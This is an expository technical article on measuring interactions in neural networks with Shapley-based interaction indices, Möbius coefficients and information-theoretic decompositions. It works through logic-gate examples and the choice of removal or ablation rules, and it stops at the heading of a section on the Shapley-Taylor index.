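# Measuring interactions in neural networks with Shapley indices and information decompositions

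## What an interaction is, and the quantities used to measure it

An interaction in a neural network is a joint effect of two or more parts that differs from the sum of their separate effects. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. It takes in numbers (the pixels of an image, coded words, the columns of a medical record) and turns them, layer by layer, into an output such as a predicted price or a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Interactions can arise among the inputs or among the network's internal components: single neurons, whole layers, the attention heads that carry information between positions in a text, or the experts, which are sub-networks that run only for some inputs.

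Most tools for explaining an output give each input one score. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) describes how this can obscure the roles of features in models of tabular data. SHAP and LIME, the most widely used tools, write a prediction as a sum of contributions from the features. The effect of a combination is spread over the features in it, so two features with similar scores may play quite different roles. In a model of medical insurance costs, for example, Oh found that smoking has a large effect by itself and a further effect that depends on the other features and changes sign at a body-mass index of 30. A single score for smoking merges the two effects. Oh also classified features by how they act, such as alone, amplified by other features, or made unnecessary by them. Across eight real datasets, 45 to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values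 fell into different classes, although the classes depend on a threshold for the smallest effect counted.

### Players, coalitions and value functions

Much of the vocabulary for joint effects comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of people can earn together and how they might divide it. The participants are called players, and any set of them is a coalition. A value function v gives each coalition S a number v(S). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes v(S) as the amount S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do.

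In a neural network, a player is an input feature, a component, or a modality (a whole channel of input, such as the image or the text) that the analyst switches on and off or observes. A coalition S is the set of players that the analyst treats as present while the rest are absent. Its value v(S) can be the model's output, the negative of its loss (its error on a task), or an amount of information. The analyst must also decide what it means for a pixel or a neuron to be absent, which is unnecessary in a made-up game because one can write down v directly.

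Game theorists usually require that the empty coalition earns nothing, v(∅) = 0, and Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal include this in their definition of a game in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. A network still produces some output when all its inputs are absent, so analysts either keep v(∅) in the formulas or subtract it from every value. Subtracting it does not change the differences between coalitions.

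A game is additive when v(S ∪ T) = v(S) + v(T) for any two coalitions that share no player. Each player then adds the same amount to every coalition, so the players do not interact. Grabisch and Roubens (1999) proved in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* that any interaction index gives zero to every group of two or more players in an additive game if it meets two conditions: the index is linear in v, and a player who adds the same amount to every coalition interacts with nobody.

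One of Shapley's examples shows the smallest case of a joint effect. One player owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless, so v(1) = v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 1. Two players also end up with $1 together in a game where each has 50 cents in savings, and in a game where each has a key to the same box containing $1.

| Game | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Shapley value of each player | v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅) |
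|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Savings | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keys | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The Shapley value is a player's marginal contribution (what the player adds on joining) averaged over all the orders in which the players can arrive. In the glove game, the first player to arrive adds nothing and the second adds $1. In the key game, the first adds $1 and the second adds nothing. Each player's average is 50 cents in all three games, so the games can be distinguished by the last column but not by their Shapley values. Grabisch and Roubens made the same criticism of values in general, which measure how much a player adds on average but don't explain why that amount is large. On their account, the gloves interact positively, the keys interact negatively, and the savers can act independently.

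### Second differences and Möbius coefficients

With more than two players, the joint effect of i and j can depend on who else is present. The second difference of i and j at a coalition T that contains neither of them is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The interaction between i and j equals j's contribution when i is present minus j's contribution when i is absent. Swapping i and j gives the same number.

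Suppose that a network has three components and gives the right answer whenever at least two of them are working. Let v(S) be 1 if the answer is right when only the components in S are working, and 0 otherwise. When component 3 is absent, components 1 and 2 are complements, since neither is of any use without the other, and their second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. When component 3 is present, they are substitutes, since either one is enough to give the right answer, and their second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore argue that an index of interaction has to take in every coalition T that the pair might join. The indices in use differ mainly in how they weight those coalitions.

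Adding the third component changes the second difference of the other two from 1 to −1. This change, −1 − 1 = −2, is the third difference of the three players at the empty coalition, and it is the same whichever of the three is treated as the one being added. Higher-order differences follow the same pattern. A third difference of zero means only that the three players have no simultaneous interaction at that coalition; pairs of them may still interact strongly.

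A different way to organise the same information is to ask what each coalition contributes that no smaller one accounts for. That quantity is the Möbius coefficient,

m(S) = the sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where |S| is the number of players in S. The signs alternate with the size of the subset. For one player the formula gives m(1) = v(1) − v(∅), and for two it gives the second difference at the empty coalition, m(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅). For three players,

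m(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅).

In the example where any two components suffice, each single component has a coefficient of 0, each pair has 1, and the trio has 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2. For every value function, the coefficients of all the subsets of a coalition add up to the coalition's value. For the full set in this example, the sum is 3 × 1 − 2 = 1. *shapiq* (2024), a paper on a software library for Shapley interactions, notes that the Möbius coefficients are the only measure with this property. Economists call them Harsanyi dividends. The coefficients keep all the information in the value function, but there are as many of them as there are coalitions, which is 2^n for n players and more than a million for twenty.

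The second difference of i and j at T is the sum of the coefficients m(L ∪ {i, j}) over all subsets L of T. It can therefore change when a player is added to T, because the sum then includes more terms. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the matching formula for a single feature i of a model, whose contribution to a coalition C is the sum of m(L ∪ {i}) over all subsets L of C.

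Since m(S) enters the total only when every member of S is present, *HarsanyiNet* (2023) interprets each coefficient as an AND relationship among the input variables of a network. This is arithmetically sound, but it needs more support as an account of what happens inside the network, because every value function has such an expansion, whatever mechanism produces it. For example, the two keys are a case of OR, but the expansion still writes their value as a sum of AND terms, 1 + 1 − 1.

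### Entropy and mutual information

The other vocabulary comes from information theory and deals with uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = − the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit (natural logarithms give nats). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits, since its result is easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has none. The entropy of two variables together, H(X, Y), follows from the same formula applied to their joint outcomes. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) = H(X, Y) − H(X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who has learned X.

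Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, never negative, and zero exactly when they are independent. Suppose we toss two fair coins, X and Z, and let N be the number of heads. N is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Once we know the first coin, N depends only on the second, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The first coin thus provides 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits of information about N, and so does the second.

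Conditional mutual information is the same reduction in uncertainty for an observer who already knows a third variable, I(X; N | Z) = H(N | Z) − H(N | X, Z). An observer who has seen the second coin has one bit of uncertainty left about the count. The first coin removes all of it, so I(X; N | Z) = 1, compared with half a bit when the second coin is unknown. The chain rule relates these quantities by I(X, Z; N) = I(Z; N) + I(X; N | Z), which here gives 1.5 = 0.5 + 1. Conditioning can also lower mutual information. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* describes the limiting case, in which the conditional mutual information is zero because the third variable completely explains the association between the other two.

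All these quantities are averages over outcomes. Williams and Beer (2010) point out in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* that two variables can therefore carry the same number of bits about a target while being informative about different outcomes.

### Two questions about a network

For the Shapley-based measures, the analyst removes parts of the network or its input, runs the network again and calculates how much the output changes. The information-theoretic measures quantify how much information the observed values of the parts provide about a target, such as the correct label or the network's own output. The analyst can compute them without changing the network, by recording values over many inputs, and the result depends on how often each combination of values occurs.

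The two questions can have different answers for the same system. For example, a network might output the number of heads shown by two coins, X + Z, with heads coded as 1. If both coins show heads and removing a coin means setting it to 0, the output is 2 with both coins, 1 with only one and 0 with neither. The second difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, as it is for any sum. But the two coins together carry 1.5 bits about the output and each alone carries only 0.5 bits, which leaves 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits that neither coin provides alone. The output responds to each coin separately, but a person trying to work out the total learns more from the first coin after seeing the second.

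The two lines of work began at almost the same time but had little to do with each other for decades. Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and in *Shapley Value*, Hart (2008) counts it among the central solution concepts of cooperative game theory. A year after Shapley, in *Multivariate information transmission*, McGill (1954) extended the analysis of transmitted information to several variables and pointed out relations with the analysis of variance. In *Multivariate information measures*, Galas and Sakhanenko (2016) credit McGill with interaction information, which is meant to capture what a set of variables carries beyond any of its subsets. In game theory, Fujimoto and colleagues credit Guillermo Owen with the first index for a pair of players, whose formula Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered twenty years later. Grabisch and Roubens supplied axioms for such indices in 1999 and remarked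 that, as far as they knew, cooperative game theory had never considered interaction. McGill's measure can be negative with three or more variables, and it is unclear what negative information would be. In 2010 Williams and Beer explained that the negative values arise because the measure confounds redundancy (information that several sources each carry) with synergy (information available only from the sources together). They proposed partial information decomposition to separate the two.

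### The small systems

Researchers in both traditions test their measures on logic gates, where anyone can check the answer by hand. Williams and Beer introduce their categories with exclusive-or (XOR) and with two copies of one variable. *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information* (Jansma, 2023) compares measures across all six non-trivial gates on two inputs. In the table below, the inputs to XOR, AND and OR are independent fair bits, so the four rows are equally likely. In the last column, the second input repeats the first and the target is that same bit, so only two rows can occur, each with probability one half.

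| X1 | X2 | XOR | AND | OR | Two copies of one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The XOR of three fair bits is the remainder when their sum is divided by 2. The eight input combinations are equally likely, and flipping any one bit flips the output, whatever the other two are.

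| X1 | X2 | X3 | XOR of three bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

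## The value function: what is paid out and what removal means

A network needs a number in every input slot to produce an output, just as every row of the truth table for OR specifies every input. To get a value v(S) for every coalition S, the analyst must therefore choose a payoff, which is the quantity v(S) measures, and a removal rule, which determines what fills the slots of players outside S. Any payoff can be combined with any removal rule. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by these two choices and by how each method condenses v into scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, says the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based work.

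### Payoffs

The simplest payoff is the network's output for one input. For a classifier, this can be the probability p of a class, log p, or the logit, which is the log of the odds p/(1 − p). The scale matters because evidence that adds up on one scale may not add up on another. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and each of two signals is on in 80% of A cases and 20% of B cases, independently within each class. The probability of A is 0.5 before we see either signal, 0.8 if we see one on, and 0.941 if we see both on. The second difference of the probabilities is 0.941 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.159. The corresponding odds are 1, 4 and 16 to 1, so the second difference of the logits is log 16 − log 4 − log 4 + log 1 = 0.

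In *PredDiff*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) hold that signals that are independent within each class should count as not interacting, so they reject raw probabilities, which fail this test. They also reject the logit, which passes with two classes but not in general with more. They use the logarithm of the probability instead. In this example it leaves a remainder of −0.44 bits for either class, which reflects the correlation between the signals. They regard such a remainder as inevitable.

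A loss payoff is the negative of the network's error, so it depends on the correct answer. It can be computed on one example or averaged over a dataset. A feature that pushes a predicted house price up always raises the output payoff, but it lowers the loss payoff if it moves the prediction further from the true price.

Explained variance is a payoff for a whole dataset, v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]), where E[Y | X_S] is the best prediction of the target Y from the features in S. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that this equals the drop in the best predictor's mean squared error when the features in S are made available to it. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same payoff to score features.

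The payoff can also be the information that the inputs in S carry about a label, v(S) = I(X_S; Y). Covert and colleagues proved that a classifier's negative average log loss equals this quantity up to an additive constant if the classifier is optimal and the removal rule is conditional. The constant cancels in every second difference.

An entropy payoff can measure the average uncertainty of a network's outputs or the uncertainty that remains when some inputs are unknown, and the two can differ. For example, a network that computes the XOR of two fair bits assigns probability 1 to one answer for every complete input. Its average output entropy is therefore 0 for every coalition, and neither input appears to contribute anything. But someone who knows only one input still has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*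 (Watson, O'Hara et al., 2023) derives the gap between the two payoffs in general.

### Removal rules for inputs

Most methods use one of four rules. In the table, x is the input under study, x_S contains its values for the features in S, and f is the network.

| Removal rule | v(S) when the payoff is the output |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline b | f(x_S, b) |
| Marginal | average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from its own distribution |
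| Conditional | average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from its distribution given X_S = x_S |
| Retraining | f_S(x_S), where f_S is a separate model trained on S alone |

A fixed baseline might be a gray pixel or a zero. Some replacements remove a feature only partly. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring an image leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. Marginal removal fills in the absent features from other rows of the data, regardless of the present features. If a patient's pregnancy is among the present features and sex is absent, about half of the filled-in records will describe pregnant men. Conditional removal draws only from rows that agree with the present features. Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional removal "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region in which real data lie.

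Marginal and conditional removal give the same values if the features are independent, and for a linear function, marginal removal is the same as a fixed baseline at the mean of each feature (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024, *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*).

Retraining a model on only the features in S ideally gives the same prediction as conditional removal. The best possible model for those features predicts E[Y | X_S], and so does the best full model when averaged over the conditional distribution. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, checked this on survey data with ten yes-or-no features about drug use. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features to predict whether a person had taken LSD. The Shapley values computed from the accuracies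 of those forests agreed with the values from conditional removal on a single fixed forest. This agreement also limits what either rule can reveal about a particular network, since a retrained model need not use its inputs as the original did.

### The OR gate under four value functions

The four values for OR on independent fair bits are simple enough to work out by hand. Because the bits are independent, the marginal and conditional rules give the same values, so one set of rows covers both.

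| Payoff and removal | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, zero baseline, at (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Output, marginal, at (0,0) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Output, marginal, at (0,1) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | +1/4 |
| Output, marginal, at (1,0) | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/4 |
| Output, marginal, at (1,1) | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/4 |
| Explained variance | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 | +1/16 |
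| Mutual information, in bits | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | +0.189 |

With a zero baseline, the input (1,1) gives the same game as the two keys. At the other three inputs, at least one bit equals its baseline, so the second difference is 0.

Under marginal removal, an absent bit is replaced by a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output averages 3/4 when both bits are absent. At (0,1), learning that the first bit is 0 lowers the expected output by 1/4, but it changes nothing if we already know that the second bit is 1. The score is +1/4 because knowing the second bit removes this negative effect, not because the two bits cooperate. At (0,0), the first zero we learn lowers the expected output by 1/4 and the second lowers it by a further 1/2. The score is negative because the two zeros reinforce each other in lowering the output. The scores average zero over the four equally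 likely inputs.

For explained variance, the best prediction from one bit is 1 or 1/2, with a variance of 1/16. The output has a variance of 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, which leaves 3/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 1/16 for the interaction. This is also the average square of the four marginal scores. Fumagalli and colleagues proved more generally that, for any function of independent features, the Möbius coefficient under explained variance is the variance of the corresponding local effect, so it can't be negative.

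Now let the payoff be mutual information with the output, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If the first bit is 1, the output is certain, and if it is 0, the output is a coin toss. Half a bit of uncertainty therefore remains on average, so each input alone provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Together the inputs provide all 0.811 bits, so the interaction score is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. An analyst who reads negative scores as substitution and positive ones as synergy would classify the same gate in opposite ways, depending on the payoff.

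### Measuring information without removing anything

Measuring mutual information requires no removal, because the analyst only records values while the network runs as usual. A player outside the coalition stays active in every run, and the analyst ignores its recorded value. A neuron can therefore get credit for information that no later layer uses.

The analyst instead assumes a distribution of inputs, by choosing the texts or images on which to record. Suppose the two inputs to OR are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with equal chance. Each input then provides 1 bit about the output, and so do both together. Subtracting the individual amounts from the joint amount gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit, instead of +0.189. With a zero baseline, the second difference of the output at (1,1) is still −1, because it depends only on the gate and the baseline.

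### Two copies of one input

The removal rules also give different results when the inputs are dependent. An example is f = x1 + x2, where X1 and X2 are always equal and are +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Value function | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, marginal | 0 | x1 | x1 | 2x1 | 0 |
| Output, conditional | 0 | 2x1 | 2x1 | 2x1 | −2x1 |
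| Explained variance | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a function adds two identical inputs, x1 and x2, which are either +1 or −1 and average 0. Under marginal removal, the missing input is replaced by its average of 0, so each input contributes its own value and the interaction is zero. Under conditional removal, either input reveals the other, so knowing one is enough to determine the output, 2x1. The interaction is then −2x1, which is −2 when the inputs are +1 and +2 when they are −1, even though the function is a plain sum. Fumagalli and colleagues give a formula for linear functions of two normally distributed inputs, and it also gives −2x1 here under conditional removal. In their formula, the interaction is zero under marginal removal and grows with the covariance under conditional removal. The Shapley value of each input is x1 under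 both rules, so a user who looked only at Shapley values would not notice which rule was used.

Marginal removal correctly assigns no interaction to a sum, because each input to an additive function has the same effect whatever values replace the others. But its scores can depend on inputs that never occur in the data. Suppose we change f = x1 + x2 to g = x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)². The extra term is zero whenever the inputs are equal, so f and g give identical outputs on all the data. When marginal removal replaces one input, it pairs +1 with −1 half of the time, and the extra term is then 4. The second difference of g is therefore −4 at both data points, compared with 0 for f. Conditional removal gives −2x1 for both functions. Frye and colleagues point out more generally that when the data satisfy such constraints, many functions agree on every real input but get different marginal scores.

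### The dispute over marginal and conditional removal

Most of the published argument about removal concerns scores for single features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal with the function f(x1, x2) = x1, where x2 is always a copy of x1 and both are 0 or 1. The function does not depend on x2, yet x2 has a nonzero Shapley value of x1/2 − 1/4 under conditional removal, compared with 0 under marginal removal. In the same example, the second difference under conditional removal is 1/2 − x1, so x1 and x2 have a nonzero interaction even though the function does not use x2.

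They prefer marginal removal because a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real features. If the analyst sets some inputs to chosen values and lets the others vary as they normally do, the expected output is exactly the marginal average.

The main objection to replacing features independently is that the network has to run on inputs that cannot occur. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a feature that an engineer defined as the product of two others. Replacing it independently almost always breaks the equation, and training has done little to determine the network's output on such inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that tends to label any picture with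 many random black pixels as a dog, so the explanation of its output for a real dog would partly reflect that tendency.

Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional removal on a synthetic task. Each of 20 features was a noisy reading of one hidden bit, and in outliers the first five features read the opposite bit. The detectors they trained found every outlier. But marginal removal failed to give those five features the highest scores in a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two-thirds with the most. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. Marginal removal failed because its replacements mixed readings of different bits, which created artificial outliers.

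They also trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero, but the conditional values changed little. I think the two disagree mainly because they measure different things, not because one is wrong.

The zero for the sex input accurately describes what the altered network computes, since its output no longer responds to that input. But an auditor looking for discrimination can't rely on it, because nearly all the decisions are the same as before the alteration.

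Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right removal rule depends on the purpose, and they test the marginal and conditional rules on two tasks. In the first, they trained a linear model of loan defaults and let each applicant reset the highest-scoring features to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when marginal scores were used to choose the features. This test favors the marginal rule by construction, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is exactly the change that resetting it produces. In the second task, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. Marginal scores improved similarly when a different training penalty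 made the model spread its weights over correlated genes. Part of the disagreement over removal rules can therefore be treated as a question of which model to train.

Conditional removal also makes scores depend on which features the analyst lists as players. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. For the AND of two independent fair bits, A and B, at the input (1,1), each bit has a conditional Shapley value of 3/8. If we list a copy of B as a third player, A's value rises to 5/12, while B and its copy get 1/6 each. The interaction between B and its copy is −1/4 when A is absent and −1/2 when A is present. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two removal rules a catch-22 and count it against Shapley-based explanations in general.

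Covert and colleagues lean toward conditional removal. They proved that when a model estimates probabilities, conditional removal is the only way to extend it to partial inputs that is consistent with the data distribution. But they concede that it can make features the model doesn't use look important, and that other rules may be better for studying how a model calculates its predictions.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes an alternative in which the analyst imagines changing the real feature and letting its effects reach the other features. For the copied inputs, the second difference of x1 + x2 then depends on why X1 and X2 are equal. If they have a common cause, changing one does not change the other, and the second difference is 0, as under marginal removal. If X1 causes X2, it is −x1. If each causes the other, it is −2x1, as under conditional removal. The analyst must therefore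 know the causal structure.

There is still no common practice for removing features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional removal as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, default to marginal removal. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest draws each absent feature separately, which produces impossible inputs even more often than ordinary marginal removal does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* endorses the advice that every paper should name the removal rule it uses.

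The choice between marginal and conditional removal matters more for interactions than for single scores. A nonzero marginal interaction means that the network's function combines the two inputs, though perhaps only on inputs that never occur. A nonzero conditional interaction may come from the function, from the correlation between the inputs, or from both.

### Removing components

Neurons and attention heads have no blank value either. Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input. Zero and mean ablation are fixed baselines, and resampling from randomly chosen inputs is a form of marginal removal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. It also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that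 minimizes the network's loss. Zero ablation is nonetheless common. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, Neuron Shapley uses it when applying Shapley values to neurons.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. The choice between them can reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose a later layer multiplies two activations that are 3 and 1 on this input and average 2 each. With zero ablation, the second difference is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3. With mean ablation, it is 3 − 6 − 2 + 4 = −1, because one activation is above its average and the other is below.

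The choice of removal rule can change an experiment's result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits in language models, small parts of a network that carry out a task. Under resample ablation, circuits performed slightly better on the band of inputs from which the researchers had extracted them, a statistically significant advantage in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. In models with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing 71 to 95% of the connections cut accuracy to below 0.4%, which left little performance to compare.

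In other cases the removal rule makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. When the researchers ablated the responsible heads, the model returned to ordinary addition in 100% of cases, whether they used zeros, means or activations from a matching ordinary prompt. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the neurons most important to one domain lowered accuracy in that domain by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and in other domains by 0.6 or 0.7 points. This agrees with the paper's main results, which come from counterfactual ablation.

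*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) bears most directly on joint effects. The task was to find backup heads in GPT-2 small. These heads take over when other heads fail, so removing one alone may reveal little. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.603 (zero replacement) and 0.753 (mean replacement), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that accounted for other ablated heads scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four replacement rules tested.

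*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation against the objection that it produces unnatural activations. If a proposed circuit depends on the ablated parts, unnatural values there should harm its performance much more often than they help, so the test is unlikely to make the circuit look better than it is. This defense does not apply to second differences. Damage to the network when one component is missing lowers v(T ∪ {i}) or v(T ∪ {j}), which are subtracted, and so raises the interaction. Damage when both are missing lowers v(T), which is added, and so reduces the interaction.

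## Shapley-based interaction indices

A value function usually has too many Möbius coefficients to read one by one, so an interaction index summarizes them as scores for single players, pairs and sometimes larger groups. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes each index as a rule that determines which groups receive a share of each coefficient m(S) and how large each share is.

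The Shapley value has the simplest rule. It splits each coefficient equally among the members of the coalition, so the value of player i is

φ(i) = the sum of m(S)/|S| over all coalitions S that contain i.

The equal split comes from the arrival orders. When player i arrives, i's contribution includes m(S) only if all the other members of S are already present. This happens in 1/|S| of the orders, because each member of S arrives last equally often. In the earlier example where any two of three components suffice, each pair has a coefficient of 1 and the trio has −2, so each component gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3.

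Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when it takes part in several interactions of opposite sign.

The XOR of three fair bits is a good test for the indices, because it has only one coefficient to share. Take an input with output 1, such as (1,0,0), and use marginal removal. If any bit is absent, a random bit replaces it and the expected output is 1/2, whatever the other two bits are. So v(S) = 1/2 for every coalition except the full one, and v(123) = 1. The trio's coefficient is

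m(123) = 1 − 3/2 + 3/2 − 1/2 = 1/2,

and all the other coefficients are zero, apart from m(∅) = 1/2, the starting value. The payoff to explain is v(123) − v(∅) = 1/2, and each bit has a Shapley value of 1/6.

### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens extended the Shapley value to groups with the Shapley interaction index (SII). For a pair, it is a weighted average of the second differences at all coalitions T of the other players. A coalition of t players has the weight

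t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain these weights with a random order. Fuse i and j into one player, shuffle all the players, and take the second difference at the set of players who precede the fused one. The coefficient m(S) enters that difference only if the fused player comes after the |S| − 2 other members of S, which has a probability of 1/(|S| − 1). Hence

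SII(i, j) = the sum of m(S)/(|S| − 1) over all coalitions S that contain both i and j.

For a group of k players, the divisor is |S| − k + 1. When k = 1, the divisor is |S|, so the index for a single player is its Shapley value.

In the XOR example, the second difference of two bits is 0 when the third bit is absent and 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2 when it is present. The fused pair comes after the third bit in half the orders, so each pair's index is 1/4.

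Four axioms, together with the Shapley values for single players, determine SII:

- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: relabeling the players relabels the scores and changes nothing else.
- Dummy: a player who adds the same amount to every coalition has no interaction with anyone.
- Recursion: the score of i and j is i's value in the game where j is always present, minus i's value in the game where j is always absent.

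The recursive axiom is easy to check on XOR. If the second bit is always present, the first and third bits add 1/2 together but nothing alone, so the first bit's Shapley value is 1/4. If the second bit is absent, the first bit's Shapley value is 0, so the difference is 1/4.

SII scores do not add up to the total payoff, because the Shapley values of single players already account for all of it and the scores of larger groups come on top. For XOR, the three single scores add up to 1/2, the three pairs add another 3/4 and the trio another 1/2, which makes 7/4 in a game with a total payoff of 1/2. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as inflation, and it grows with the size of the interaction. If n features produce an output of 1 only when all of them are present, each pair gets 1/(n − 1), so the pairs together get n/2.

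SII scores need not add up to a fixed total, which is a fault only if they are meant to be shares of that total. SII can also be read as an average second difference, and averages for overlapping groups need not add up to any particular value. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, call the choice between the recursive axiom and a fixed total subjective.

### Why the common axioms leave a choice

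The Shapley-based indices all satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Grabisch and Roubens proved that a whole class of indices satisfies these three axioms, which Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues call cardinal interaction indices in *SHAP-IQ*. Each one is a weighted sum of differences like those above, and the weights depend only on the sizes of the group and of the coalition it joins. With three players, the score of a pair is *a* times its second difference without the third player plus *b* times its second difference with that player, for any *a* and *b*. SII sets both weights to 1/2.

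The Banzhaf interaction index also belongs to the class. It weights every coalition of the other players equally, so it agrees with SII for pairs among three players but not among four. With four players, a pair can join the empty coalition, either of the other two players alone, or both together. The Banzhaf weights for these coalitions are 1/4 each, and the SII weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, in that order.

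A fourth axiom, efficiency, makes the Shapley value unique. It requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all players. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) observes that the four axioms no longer determine a unique index when the maximum order is above one. For example, take a game whose only nonzero coefficient is m(123) = 1. If only single players receive scores, symmetry gives each player the same score a, and efficiency requires 3a = 1, so a = 1/3. If each pair also receives a score b, efficiency requires 3a + 3b = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. An efficient interaction index therefore needs a further condition, and the three main indices use different ones.

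### Shapley-Taylor

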